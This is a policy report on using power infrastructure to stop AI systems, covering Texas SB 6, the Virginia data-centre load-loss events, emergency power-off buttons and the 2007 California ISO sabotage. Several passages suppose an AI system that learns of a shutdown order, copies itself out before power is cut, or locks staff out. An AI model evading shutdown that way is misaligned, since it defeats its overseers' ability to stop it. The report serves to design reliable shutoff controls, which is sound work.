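People who want to govern AI through its electricity supply argue that conditions on grid connection would slow AI development, because a government could refuse large connections, delay them or grant them in stages. They also argue that conditions would make development more visible, because a regulator could ask who will use the computers, whether they will train the most advanced models and what backup power the site has, and hold up the connection until another authority had checked the answers.

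The Memphis case strongly suggests that developers facing limits on grid power will generate their own. xAI had turbines running within weeks of opening Colossus, and had 27 on site at Colossus 2 within about five months. With $10 million or more per megawatt per year at stake, few developers would wait for a substation if they could avoid it. Their main obstacle is the supply of turbines. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large models at more than five years. To make conditions on power effective, a government could apply them to turbines and gas connections as well as to the grid. In Memphis, that would have required action by two states, because the computers are in Tennessee and the power plant is in Mississippi.

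The evidence better supports the claim about visibility. Colossus 2's neighbours could hear its turbines, and campaigners counted them from the air and from satellite images. But by July, xAI's public figure for the number of turbines was less than half the regulators' count, and none of this evidence showed what the computers were doing. A connection agreement that required disclosure would have given regulators better information than the NAACP pieced together from photographs and emails.

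Critics also expect developers to move abroad. A strict limit in one country gives them a reason to build in another, and users anywhere can reach the finished model over the internet. Building a new site takes time, but a country that wanted the investment could speed up permits. The US government's motion in the xAI case lists American dominance in AI among the policies that justify dismissing the lawsuit. A government with that aim is unlikely to cap its own developers' electricity unless it expects rival countries to do the same.

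## A law that requires remote disconnection: Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires utilities to prepare to cut the supply of large new electricity users in an emergency. Senate Bill 6, in force since 20 June 2025, is the closest existing law to the remote shutoff proposed for AI, but its purpose is to protect the grid when electricity runs short. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, mentions neither AI nor data centres. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6*, one aim is to protect other customers from outages by making large users share the cuts. The final version passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 0 and the House by 103 to 25.

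### Which sites the duty covers

The Act's duty to be disconnectable is in a separate subsection that sets no minimum size. It applies to any customer who takes power at transmission voltage (the high voltage of long-distance lines) and whose load joined the grid after 31 December 2025, so on a plain reading it covers a 40 MW data centre with a transmission connection. Lawyers usually describe the Act as a law for sites of 75 MW or more, as Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025) does, but that threshold governs the Act's standards for connecting to the grid and its rules on backup generators.

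The disconnection requirement doesn't apply to industrial plants where a power cut would endanger life, or to natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical. An ordinary data centre would probably not qualify as either. Sites of any size that connected before 2026 are also exempt, and the subsection doesn't specify whether a later expansion would make them subject to the requirement. A site that runs entirely on its own power plant has no utility supply to cut.

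Sites of 75 MW or more have had only about seven months to connect under the new duty. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for grid connections, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of that size. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause. If ERCOT lifts it, the duty could soon cover a lot of demand. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, with a combined demand of 66.4 GW, in the top tier of its queue. The Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

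### What the utilities must install

Under the Act, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, must require ERCOT to ensure that each utility has a protocol for curtailing these customers, and any equipment the protocol needs, before they connect. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill describes the customers as having to install the equipment, but the enacted wording doesn't specify who buys or owns it.

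The Act also doesn't mention breakers, communication links, response times or tests. Even the word "remote" comes from the regulator. A presentation by one of the Commission's attorneys, *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025), lists the item as "remote curtailment equipment". Van Winkle said in October 2025 that the Commission had not yet decided whether it needed a rule on the subject. Its main rules of 2026 cover other matters: data centres that share a site with an existing power plant (March), staying connected through brief grid disturbances (July) and the terms of connection (September).

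A utility could therefore comply by fitting a remotely controlled breaker at the site's substation. It could perhaps also comply by arranging to telephone the site and have the staff reduce the load. Both methods would help in a shortage, but the telephone procedure would not work if the operator refused to cooperate.

### The separate power to order a site onto backup

The Act also gives ERCOT a power separate from disconnection. New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more must tell their utility about backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order a site with such generators to either run them or curtail its load. The order can't override pollution limits, so a site that has used up its permitted generator hours would have to curtail.

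Generators that can export power to the grid don't count as backup under this provision. McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation* concludes that ERCOT can apply the provision to a data centre beside a power plant only if the plant covers half of the site's demand and cannot export.

The Act also creates a voluntary scheme that pays large users to reduce demand. Utility Dive reports that participants could slow down or switch to their own generators.

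| Provision | Sites covered | When ERCOT can use it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection or curtailment | Transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025, with two exemptions | During firm load shed, when utilities cut off ordinary customers | None specified; the utility confers with the customer if feasible |
| Order to use backup or curtail | New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more with enough backup generation | After nearly all market reserves are in use | "Reasonable notice" |
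| Paid reduction | Volunteers of 75 MW or more | Before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours |

A site can keep computing on its own power under all three. Switching to diesel generators helps the grid as much as shutting down, because either way the data centre stops drawing grid power.

### From ERCOT's control room to the breaker

When Texas runs short of electricity, ERCOT monitors its reserves, the spare capacity that it can call on quickly. According to TCEC, a Texas electric cooperative, the three emergency levels begin when reserves fall below 2,500, 2,000 and 1,500 MW and ERCOT does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. Large industrial users with emergency contracts lose their supply at the second level, and firm load shed begins at the third. ERCOT can also go straight to the third level if the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stays below 59.91 hertz for 20 consecutive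 minutes, according to its operating manual (ERCOT, 2024).

ERCOT then tells the utilities how many megawatts to cut. Public.Law's *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076* bases each utility's share on its past peak demand in that season. If ERCOT ordered a cut of 1,000 MW, a utility with a tenth of that peak demand would have to cut 100 MW.

The utility's control room chooses which customers to cut. If a data centre covered by the Act is among them, staff should consult it first as far as they can, and the two may agree on a partial reduction. If they don't, and the utility has fitted a remotely controlled breaker, an operator sends the command and the breaker opens in a fraction of a second. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps. Most of the delay would come from people making decisions and telephone calls.

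Inside the data centre, the batteries take over and the generators start. The computers may keep running, as they did when data centres in Virginia lost grid power in 2024 and 2025. Once reserves recover, ERCOT ends the order and the utility closes the breaker to restore grid power.

ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) also authorises its operators to shed firm load when the flow on the network exceeds a safe operating limit, even if there is no shortage. This decision still depends on the state of the grid, not on what the customer is doing with the electricity.

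### Objections from data-centre companies

Companies have objected to the cost of the rules made under the Act. The Commission's draft connection standards of March 2026 included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW site. They also required a deposit of the same size before ERCOT would study a connection, and a customer who later reduced or abandoned the project would have lost about 80 percent of the deposit. According to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), the commissioners stressed that this was only a draft and encouraged companies to comment. In September they adopted a version without the fee and with longer deadlines for starting up (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

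The Commission was firmer about sites that drop off the grid on their own. Its July rules require data centres to stay connected through temporary disturbances, and those that don't may be ordered to disconnect. Technology companies said this could cost them billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, but the commissioners approved the rules 5 to 0. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a member of the Commission's staff, who argued that the danger to the grid grows with every large computing site that connects.

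Van Winkle responds to the general complaint about regulation by arguing that early standards can encourage investment because developers know what to expect. The Act exempts existing sites from the disconnection duty, which presumably made it easier for the industry to accept.

### The rejected proposal in PJM

PJM, the eastern grid operator, tried to go further than Texas by deciding which customers lose power first. Its plan would have made large new users arrange extra power supplies or risk being cut off before everyone else in an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected that part in October 2026 because it considered the choice of customers a matter for the states, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC did let PJM keep a registry of large users. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that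 data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but wanted state regulators to write the rule.

The AI Now Institute's *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies* reports that technology companies opposed the state legislators' proposal for interruptible service, which would let PJM interrupt data centres' supply at peak times. By December 2026, PJM and five other grid operators had filed new proposals at FERC's request. The subjects FERC had told them to address included flexible service for users that can reduce their demand on request, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

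As a state, Texas could legislate on which customers lose power first, but Senate Bill 6 doesn't generally require data centres to be cut off before others. Data centres that share a site with an existing power plant may be an exception. ERCOT has said it will recommend that they curtail before other firm customers, and the Commission can make this a condition of approval. In July 2026 the Commission approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the site curtail rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

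### Using the law in an AI emergency

An AI shutoff law could reuse much of this system. Utilities already have control rooms staffed day and night and know how to carry out an order from ERCOT. In February 2021 they used the same chain of command to cut power to millions of homes during a winter storm. The timing of the duty is also worth copying, since a developer who needs a grid connection has a strong reason to accept the equipment. The Commission's staff have drafted a standard connection contract that would require customers to report their energy use and allow audits. A future law could require the auditors to check shutoff equipment too.

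The Act does not require tests of the disconnection equipment, and it has no rule about who pays if a site is cut off by mistake. Based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centres earn, a 500 MW site would lose about $14 million to $16 million for each day without power.

If a developer lost control of an AI system at that 500 MW site on a mild night, when the grid has plenty of power, Senate Bill 6 would not let ERCOT order a cut to the site's supply. ERCOT's engineers also have no particular ability to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, so a new law would have to name someone else to make that decision and pass the order to them. The July rules are the closest Texas has come to disconnecting a data centre for its conduct, but they concern how its equipment responds to grid disturbances.

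The cut would also affect the grid differently. Losing 500 MW of demand helps restore the balance between supply and demand in a shortage, but on a mild night it would raise the grid's frequency. ERCOT would therefore need a few minutes' warning to reduce generation, or enough automatic reserves to absorb the change. Consulting the customer first is sensible in a shortage but might be a mistake here, because an AI system with access to the company's messages could learn of the order and try to copy itself elsewhere before the breaker opened. Remote control also creates a target for attackers, so the law would have to require protection for the utility's systems.

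The Act does not require a site to stay off after it has been disconnected. Customers in the paid scheme must stay curtailed until the grid emergency ends or they can safely return, but the disconnection duty has no rule on reconnection. After an AI emergency, the breaker would need to stay open until investigators agreed that the AI system could restart, regardless of the grid's condition.

The Act's largest gap is backup power. ERCOT can order a data centre to start its generators, but the Act gives nobody the authority to order them shut off. To stop the computers, a law would have to require a second remotely controlled breaker, between the backup supplies and the racks, and give someone the authority to open it.

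## Data centres that lost the grid and kept running: Virginia, 2024 and 2025

The backup power that Senate Bill 6 leaves in place has already kept dozens of data centres running when they lost the grid. On the evening of 10 July 2024, sites in Northern Virginia that together drew about 1,500 MW dropped off the public grid within moments, without any order to do so, and ran on their own batteries and generators. It happened again in February 2025, and on a larger scale in July 2026. These accidents are probably the best available evidence of what would happen if a government cut a whole region's data centres off the grid.

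### Six faults in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that monitors the grid and writes its reliability standards, gives the most detailed account of the first event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. The breakers at both ends of the line correctly opened and cleared the short circuit.

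Most line faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire, so utilities usually let the breakers close again automatically to restore service. Here, the breakers at each end of the line made three attempts. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, and the other four came separately. Every attempt reconnected the short-circuited line, so the area had six faults in 82 seconds, including the original one. Each fault pulled the voltage nearby down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds, and all six together lasted about a third of a second.

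In the usual battery design, a data centre's UPS powers the computers during a voltage dip and returns them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the site is off the grid only briefly. But many of the Virginian sites also had control logic that counted the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone manually switched it back. In a presentation, Bauer (2025), a NERC engineer, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. It makes sense for a single building, since repeated dips may mean that the grid is about to fail, and the batteries have only a few minutes of charge.

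At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. Some sites also had a rotary UPS, in which a flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. These systems switch over at the first dip, and staff normally have to switch them back by hand too.

The data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, disconnected all of this load, and grid operators had not expected it. Those controls and the line's breakers all worked as designed, but each attempt to restore the line added to the number of disturbances the controls had counted. The sites disconnected together because so many of them used similar settings.

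### The second event

On 17 February 2025 another high-voltage line malfunctioned in Virginia, and about 40 data centres switched to backup power at once. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, first reported the details in the Wall Street Journal a year later. They count about 70 sites in the 2024 event, whereas Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counts 60. PJM puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW in both cases.

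PJM quickly reduced the supply of electricity to match, and neither event became an emergency. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, told Blunt and Hiller that he worried about the same thing happening with 3,000 or 5,000 MW. It happened with 3,000 MW less than five months after their article appeared.

### The computers stayed on

NERC's review of the 2024 event mentions no interruption to the computers. If the utility had opened the breakers at all those sites that evening, the result inside the buildings would have been much the same. If a regulator had ordered the disconnection to stop an AI system, the utility's meters would have shown the site's demand fall to zero while the system kept running.

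How long a site can run without the grid depends mostly on its fuel. Batteries power it for the first few minutes, then generators can run until their tanks are empty. Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or two. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator converts a little under 40 percent of that to electricity. A 100 MW site therefore burns about 26,000 litres an hour, most of a road tanker's load, and needs about 630,000 litres for a full day. With regular deliveries it could run for much longer. Blocking them would stop the site only after a day or more, which is too slow for an emergency.

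Virginia's environmental regulator has issued data centres permits covering about 10,000 backup generators, according to research described in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. Bloomberg's *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm* (2026) reports that before a winter storm in January 2026, the US Secretary of Energy asked grid operators to make backup power available from data centres and other facilities, and estimated the unused backup capacity nationwide at 35 GW.

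Cutting grid power would not affect every AI site in the same way. The Virginian cluster mainly serves internet and cloud companies, which pay for continuous service. A trained AI model serving users from one of these buildings would have kept running, but a training centre without batteries or generators would have stopped at the first serious voltage dip. Sites with permanent power plants of their own, such as xAI's, could run for as long as they had gas. A regulator would need to know what other power a site had before relying on the utility's breaker to shut it down.

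### Why a sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid

The generators in large power stations spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). When demand suddenly falls, steam and gas keep pushing the turbines as hard as before, but the generators meet less resistance, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Automatic controls then reduce the output of some stations until supply and demand balance again. If the frequency rises too far, stations disconnect to protect their equipment. If too many disconnect, the surplus turns into a shortage and customers lose power.

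The voltage also rises, mostly near the data centres that have disconnected. Power lines lose some voltage when they carry a heavy current, and utilities switch on capacitors to compensate. When the current drops, the lines lose less voltage, but the capacitors still raise it. In July 2024 the voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitors to lower it.

Engineers estimate the change in frequency by dividing the lost load by the grid's frequency response, which is the number of megawatts that it takes to move the frequency by a given amount:

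change in frequency = lost load ÷ frequency response

In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. If it started at exactly 60 Hz, the loss of 1,500 MW of demand raised it by 0.047 Hz. This gives a rough figure, from one summer evening, of 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz for the eastern grid's response. NERC's published minimum requirements in the late 2010s were much lower, at 1,015 MW per 0.1 Hz for the eastern grid and 381 MW for the smaller Texas grid. NERC wrote them for the loss of power stations, which lowers the frequency, but they also give a cautious estimate for a rise.

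| Grid and assumed response | Rise after losing 1,500 MW | Rise after losing 5,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern, as in July 2024 (3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz) | 0.05 Hz | 0.16 Hz |
| Eastern, at NERC's minimum (1,015 MW per 0.1 Hz) | 0.15 Hz | 0.49 Hz |
| Texas, at NERC's minimum (381 MW per 0.1 Hz) | 0.39 Hz | 1.3 Hz |

The Texas grid's frequency response is probably stronger than its minimum. If it exceeded that minimum by the same factor as the eastern grid's response did, a sudden loss of 5,000 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.4 Hz. But ERCOT estimates that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once would put the whole system at risk of failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. At the minimum response, a 2,600 MW loss would raise the frequency by about 0.7 Hz.

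ERCOT (2024) describes eight smaller, sudden losses of load in Texas, all at one industrial site on the coast between 2020 and 2023. The grid's frequency rose to as much as about 60.11 Hz and took up to seven minutes to recover. ERCOT also warned in November 2024 that one fault on a major line in Far West Texas could remove more than 1,000 MW of computing and similar load.

The formula is an approximation. It treats the response as constant, although the response varies with the time of day and with which power stations are running. It also leaves out voltage, which mattered more in the largest event so far.

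On 22 July 2026, at 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to switch as well. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of about 3,800 MW. Texas RE gives a figure of roughly 3,000 MW for this event, which is close to the first group alone. PJM ordered power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's members, calls it the largest load transfer PJM has experienced.

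The second wave suggests that deliberately disconnecting one group of sites could raise the voltage enough to make others disconnect too, so the grid might lose much more load than planned.

### What an emergency cut of many sites would need

Cutting off a single AI site looks manageable for the grid. The largest site on Epoch AI's list has a capacity of 1,246 MW, which is less than the eastern grid lost in July 2024 and about half of ERCOT's danger level. A weak part of the network could still have voltage problems, but the operator would not need to shut the site down gradually to protect the grid as a whole.

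Stopping every large site in a region is harder. PJM (2026) estimates that it already serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load, its term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites of 50 MW or more. Losing all of it at once would remove more than two and a half times as much load as the July 2026 event. Staggering the cut is the obvious precaution. If PJM disconnected 1,500 MW at five-minute intervals, slightly longer than the frequency took to settle in 2024, it would need seven steps and half an hour. ERCOT could remove 5,000 MW in about the same time by cutting 1,000 MW every seven minutes.

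Grid operators would also need a warning, to give them time to prepare to lower the voltage and choose which power stations to turn down. In the PJM example, stations would have to cut their output by 1,500 MW every five minutes. Gas and hydroelectric plants can often do this, and large batteries can absorb surplus power by charging. But a power station has a minimum output below which it can't run steadily, and on nights when demand is low, many are already near it. Operators would have to keep enough flexible stations running above their minimum, or enough batteries partly empty, whenever they might receive such an order.

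PJM can warn large customers to be ready to switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes, a procedure that could serve as a model. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, reports that PJM issued this warning for three utility areas on the evening of 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, but never had to follow it with an order. When customers switch on request, the operator can schedule the change, which it could not do in the Virginia events.

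These steps take time that an AI emergency may not allow. A model with a terabyte of parameters could be copied out over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, well before a half-hour sequence finished. Warning the sites could also alert the AI system. Time is similarly short when customers suddenly reduce their demand, which NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes as "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

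The conflict is less severe if the government knows which site is dangerous, because it could cut power to that site immediately and to the others in steps. It could also order every site's network links closed at the start, which would hardly affect the grid. However, this would depend on the network operators and would interrupt everyone else who used those sites.

Another option is to disconnect the sites from the grid first and cut power to the computers afterwards. PJM could move the sites to their generators in steps, as set out in its warning procedure. Once they were off the grid, a signal could open the breakers between the backup supplies and the racks at every site simultaneously, without disturbing the grid. The computers would keep running during the transfer, so this suits a precautionary shutdown better than stopping a system that is already copying itself.

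### NERC's alerts and the new rules

NERC published its review in January 2025 and issued an alert with recommendations for grid companies that September. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, the responses showed that most of these companies lacked adequate procedures for data centres, and that for 77 percent of the 33,282 MW of data-centre load NERC evaluated, grid models could not predict what the sites would do during a disturbance. Without such predictions, planners also can't reliably tell how a site's neighbours will react when its power is deliberately cut.

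On 4 May 2026 NERC moved to its highest level of alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting each site's UPS settings, testing its equipment before it starts up, recording how it behaves during faults and helping it stay connected through them. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't fine them for ignoring the advice.

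Two of the recommendations would help a government that wanted to control AI sites. NERC wants planners to ask what each site is for, including how much of it trains AI models and how much runs finished ones, and to study the site again if its use changes significantly. It also wants grid operators to have a direct communication link to each site, by voice or through their control systems, and to send instructions over it to prevent emergencies. A regulator could find the relevant sites from the planners' records and warn them over the same links. But an instruction sent this way works only if the site obeys it.

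On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for these sites by 31 December, along with rules for registering their owners or operators. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027 (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). NERC first proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more, then raised the threshold to 50 MW, with a grid connection of at least 100 kilovolts (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC sent proposals to FERC in November.

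This first set will not specify how severe a dip data centres must withstand. NERC expects to add that requirement, known as ride-through, in 2027. PJM did not want to wait, and on 16 November 2026 it asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules for sites of 50 MW or more. These would start on 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event had the data centres followed them. The first sites built to Texas's ride-through standard were also close to starting up that month. Cooper (2026), who runs a company that sells to this market, argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that these sites prove firm rules need not slow development. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has asked NERC to take account of what the equipment can do and not to single out one industry.

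Ride-through keeps a site on the grid when a nearby fault would otherwise lead its controls to disconnect it, while a shutoff stops the computers when someone decides they must stop. A site could meet every ride-through requirement and have no remote shutoff, or the reverse. A site can also have both, because its controls can keep it connected through a 60-millisecond voltage dip and still open a breaker when they receive a valid command.

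Protecting the grid and cutting off AI systems quickly conflict in one design. Suppose every AI site in Virginia had a fail-safe shutoff that cut its power whenever it stopped receiving a permission signal from one government control room. If the control room's transmitter failed, the sites would all disconnect at once, as they did after the third voltage disturbance, and thousands of megawatts of demand would leave the grid. To avoid that, each site could wait a different length of time before shutting down, or the signal could come from several independent transmitters. Longer waits would protect the grid better, but they would also give an AI system more time to act after someone had deliberately withdrawn permission.

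## The emergency power-off button: California's grid operator, 2007

The emergency power-off button in many data centres cuts power downstream of the batteries, so the computers stop instead of switching to backup power as they did in Virginia. It is usually red and near the exit, and its main purpose is to protect firefighters.

### What the electrical code requires

Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most American states and cities adopt as law, covers rooms for information technology equipment. Section 645.10 requires a control, within easy reach of staff and emergency crews, that cuts power to all the electronic equipment in the room, though the lights can stay on. A similar control must shut off the ventilation and close the smoke dampers, and one button may do both jobs. According to *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012), from the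 trade magazine EC&M, the power must be cut so that firefighters can use hoses in the room without touching live equipment.

Lamendola notes in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that a UPS or generator may still be powering the room, so the button has to disconnect the circuits leaving the UPS as well as any coming straight from the grid. The companion rule, 645.11, as quoted by an anonymous member of an electricians' forum, requires the switch to disconnect the battery from its load too.

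In a common design, pressing the button completes a circuit. Current then flows to the shunt trips of one or more breakers, or operates a contactor, a heavy switch moved by an electromagnet. The computers lose power at once, and no software is involved. But this design is not fail-safe, because if the button's wire breaks, pressing it does nothing.

The code doesn't always require the button. Article 645 lets designers use cheaper wiring methods, mostly for cables under raised floors, if the room meets six conditions, one of which is having the button. Designers who wire the room to the ordinary standard can leave it out. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building inspector who writes as jar546 says that the 2026 edition still allows this, and admits having required the button for years without knowing it was optional. According to EC&M, designers who choose not to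 use Article 645 nearly always do so to avoid the button.

A government therefore can't assume that an AI data centre has an emergency power-off switch. California's rule is stricter, at least as written. *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations, a workplace-safety rule dating from 1986, requires the same kind of switch and lists only one exception, for certain integrated electrical systems.

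### From one room to a campus

Article 645 applies to a room, or to a zone within it, because firefighters only need the power off where they are working. Stopping an AI system would usually require cutting power to every room the system might be using. Meta's 150 MW site has twenty data halls in five buildings. If each hall had its own button and a guard took three minutes to get from one to the next, pressing them all would take about an hour. Meanwhile, the training software could restart in the halls that still had power.

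Buildings on a campus may also have their own transformers, batteries and generators, so no single breaker downstream of the backup supplies feeds them all. The operator would have to run wires from one master button to the breakers in every building, or send them a command over a network. With either method, a mistaken press would cost far more because it would shut down twenty halls instead of one.

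### One press in Folsom

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid and its wholesale electricity market from Folsom, near Sacramento. In April 2007 a contract computer administrator there had a dispute with his employer. WHTop's *Contractor Charged in Grid Shutdown* (2007), citing the criminal complaint, reports that he had full access to the network until the week of 9 April, when his access was suspended because of the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning* reported that his employer had warned that he should be kept out of the building, but he still got past the card readers and a handprint scanner.

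At 11:23 p.m. on Sunday 15 April, someone pressed the emergency button in the data centre. According to the FBI's affidavit, as described in SecurityInfoWatch's *FBI Arrests One in Power-Grid Sabotage*, the contractor broke the glass plate over the button with a hammer and cut power to most of the data centre. The computers that the agency used to buy and sell energy in real time went down. The agency lost contact with the western energy market for two hours, according to court documents cited by the Los Angeles Times (2007).

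The computers took longer to restore than the market link. California ISO (2007) announced that its markets were working by 3:00 a.m. and that all systems were back by 6:00 a.m., more than six and a half hours after the button was pressed. *Unix admin tried to axe power grid* (2007) reports that 20 technicians spent about seven hours on the recovery and that the outage cost an estimated $14,000. That is $100 per technician-hour, so the estimate probably covers little besides their labor.

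The next day the contractor emailed a threat, and about 500 people evacuated the three buildings while a second control centre took over the grid. He pleaded guilty that December and faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine (McMillan, 2007, *Admin Faces Prison for Trying to Axe California Power Grid*).

As designed, one press of the button cut the power, and the room's backup supplies did not keep the computers running. One person could trigger the shutoff alone. Suspending the contractor's network access did not prevent this, because the button required no password. In an AI emergency this would be an advantage, since staff could still turn off their servers if a system had locked them out.

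Pressing the button did not black out California, although the contractor told a friend that he had tried to shut off the grid. UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007) reports an investigator's view that the loss of market communication left the grid vulnerable to shortages. But the system that controls the grid kept working, and California ISO credited the redundancy in its computers. The same kind of redundancy would be a problem for someone trying to stop an AI system.

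### British Airways: the cost of a bad restart

Ten years later, a power cut in a data centre did much more damage. On 27 May 2017, at the start of a holiday weekend, British Airways lost power at its main data centre near Heathrow. Willie Walsh, chief executive of its parent company IAG, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply and that a surge caused major damage when the supply was reconnected. Weiss and Katz (2017) report in *British Airways* that the engineer had permission to be on site but not "to do what he did". The airline had earlier blamed the surge for the damage to its servers, according to Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017).

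The failure stranded about 75,000 passengers. Weiss and Katz count 479 cancelled flights on the first day, 59 percent of the timetable, and 193 on the second. Walsh later gave shareholders a total of 726, according to The Independent. IAG first estimated the cost at about £80 million, or over £1,000 per passenger. *British Airways Owner Says Data Center Outage Cost £80M* (Tadeo and Jasper, 2017) reports that this estimate included lost revenue as well as rebooking and compensation. In its half-year accounts, British Airways (2017) put the extra compensation and baggage claims alone at £56 million.

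All of this comes from the company's own account. BTW Media found no published forensic report, and nobody outside the company knows why the backup systems failed to take over. But if Walsh was right, the careless restart did more harm than the power cut. He found the mistake of cutting the power easier to understand than the mistake of restoring it, according to ITPro's *A power surge caused British Airways' IT outage* (2017).

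Servers draw a burst of current when they start, so engineers normally restart them in groups, checking the supply, and then get the software working again. About 200 of the airline's systems exchanged messages through the hardware that failed, and by the time these systems recovered, aircraft, crews and bags were in the wrong places. A training centre that saves regular checkpoints would lose much less from a sudden cut. A company whose models run other firms' bookings or deliveries could face losses closer to the airline's, and officials who knew this might hesitate to order a cut.

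### Guards against mistaken presses

Data-centre managers worry most about spurious trips, or unneeded shutoffs, and Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that they dread the buttons for this reason. According to EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*, the National Electrical Code has explicitly allowed extra protection against unintended presses since 2011, and it gives critical operations more freedom in designing the controls. Each of these safeguards has a drawback in a real emergency.

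| Guard | What it prevents | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Cover or breakaway lock | Knocking or leaning on the button | A few seconds |
| Clear signs | Mistaking it for the button that opens the door | None |
| Two-step action, such as two buttons pressed together | A single careless movement | A stranger may not know the second step, and there are more parts to fail |
| Delay with an alarm and a cancel button | A mistake that someone notices in time | The equipment stays live, and someone can cancel a justified shutoff |
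| Alarm on the cover | Nothing by itself, but it brings guards | None |
| Separate buttons for each zone | Losing the whole room | Someone has to press all of them |
| No button | Every mistaken press | Staff must find the right breakers and open them by hand |

A delay is a bigger problem for a firefighter than for someone trying to stop an AI system from copying itself. In 30 seconds, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry only about 4 percent of a model with a terabyte of parameters. When the target is an AI system, the cancel button is a greater danger than the delay, especially if the delay runs on a computer that the system can reach.

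Most of these safeguards are designed to prevent accidents. The contractor in Folsom broke the glass with a hammer, and he would have pressed a second button too. A delay before the power went off might have helped if a security guard had been nearby. Cancelling his building access along with his network account would have been simpler, and would not have slowed anyone with a good reason to press the button.

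### What a remote button needs

A remote button needs a link between the person giving the order and the breakers. If the power stays on when that link fails, anyone can disable the shutoff by cutting the cable. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that a compromised shutoff mechanism should default to disconnection. This default carries the same risk of spurious trips as a permission signal. A compromise is to send a small monitoring current through the wire, or a regular test message over the network, and raise an alarm when it stops. Staff would then have a set time to repair the link before the power went off.

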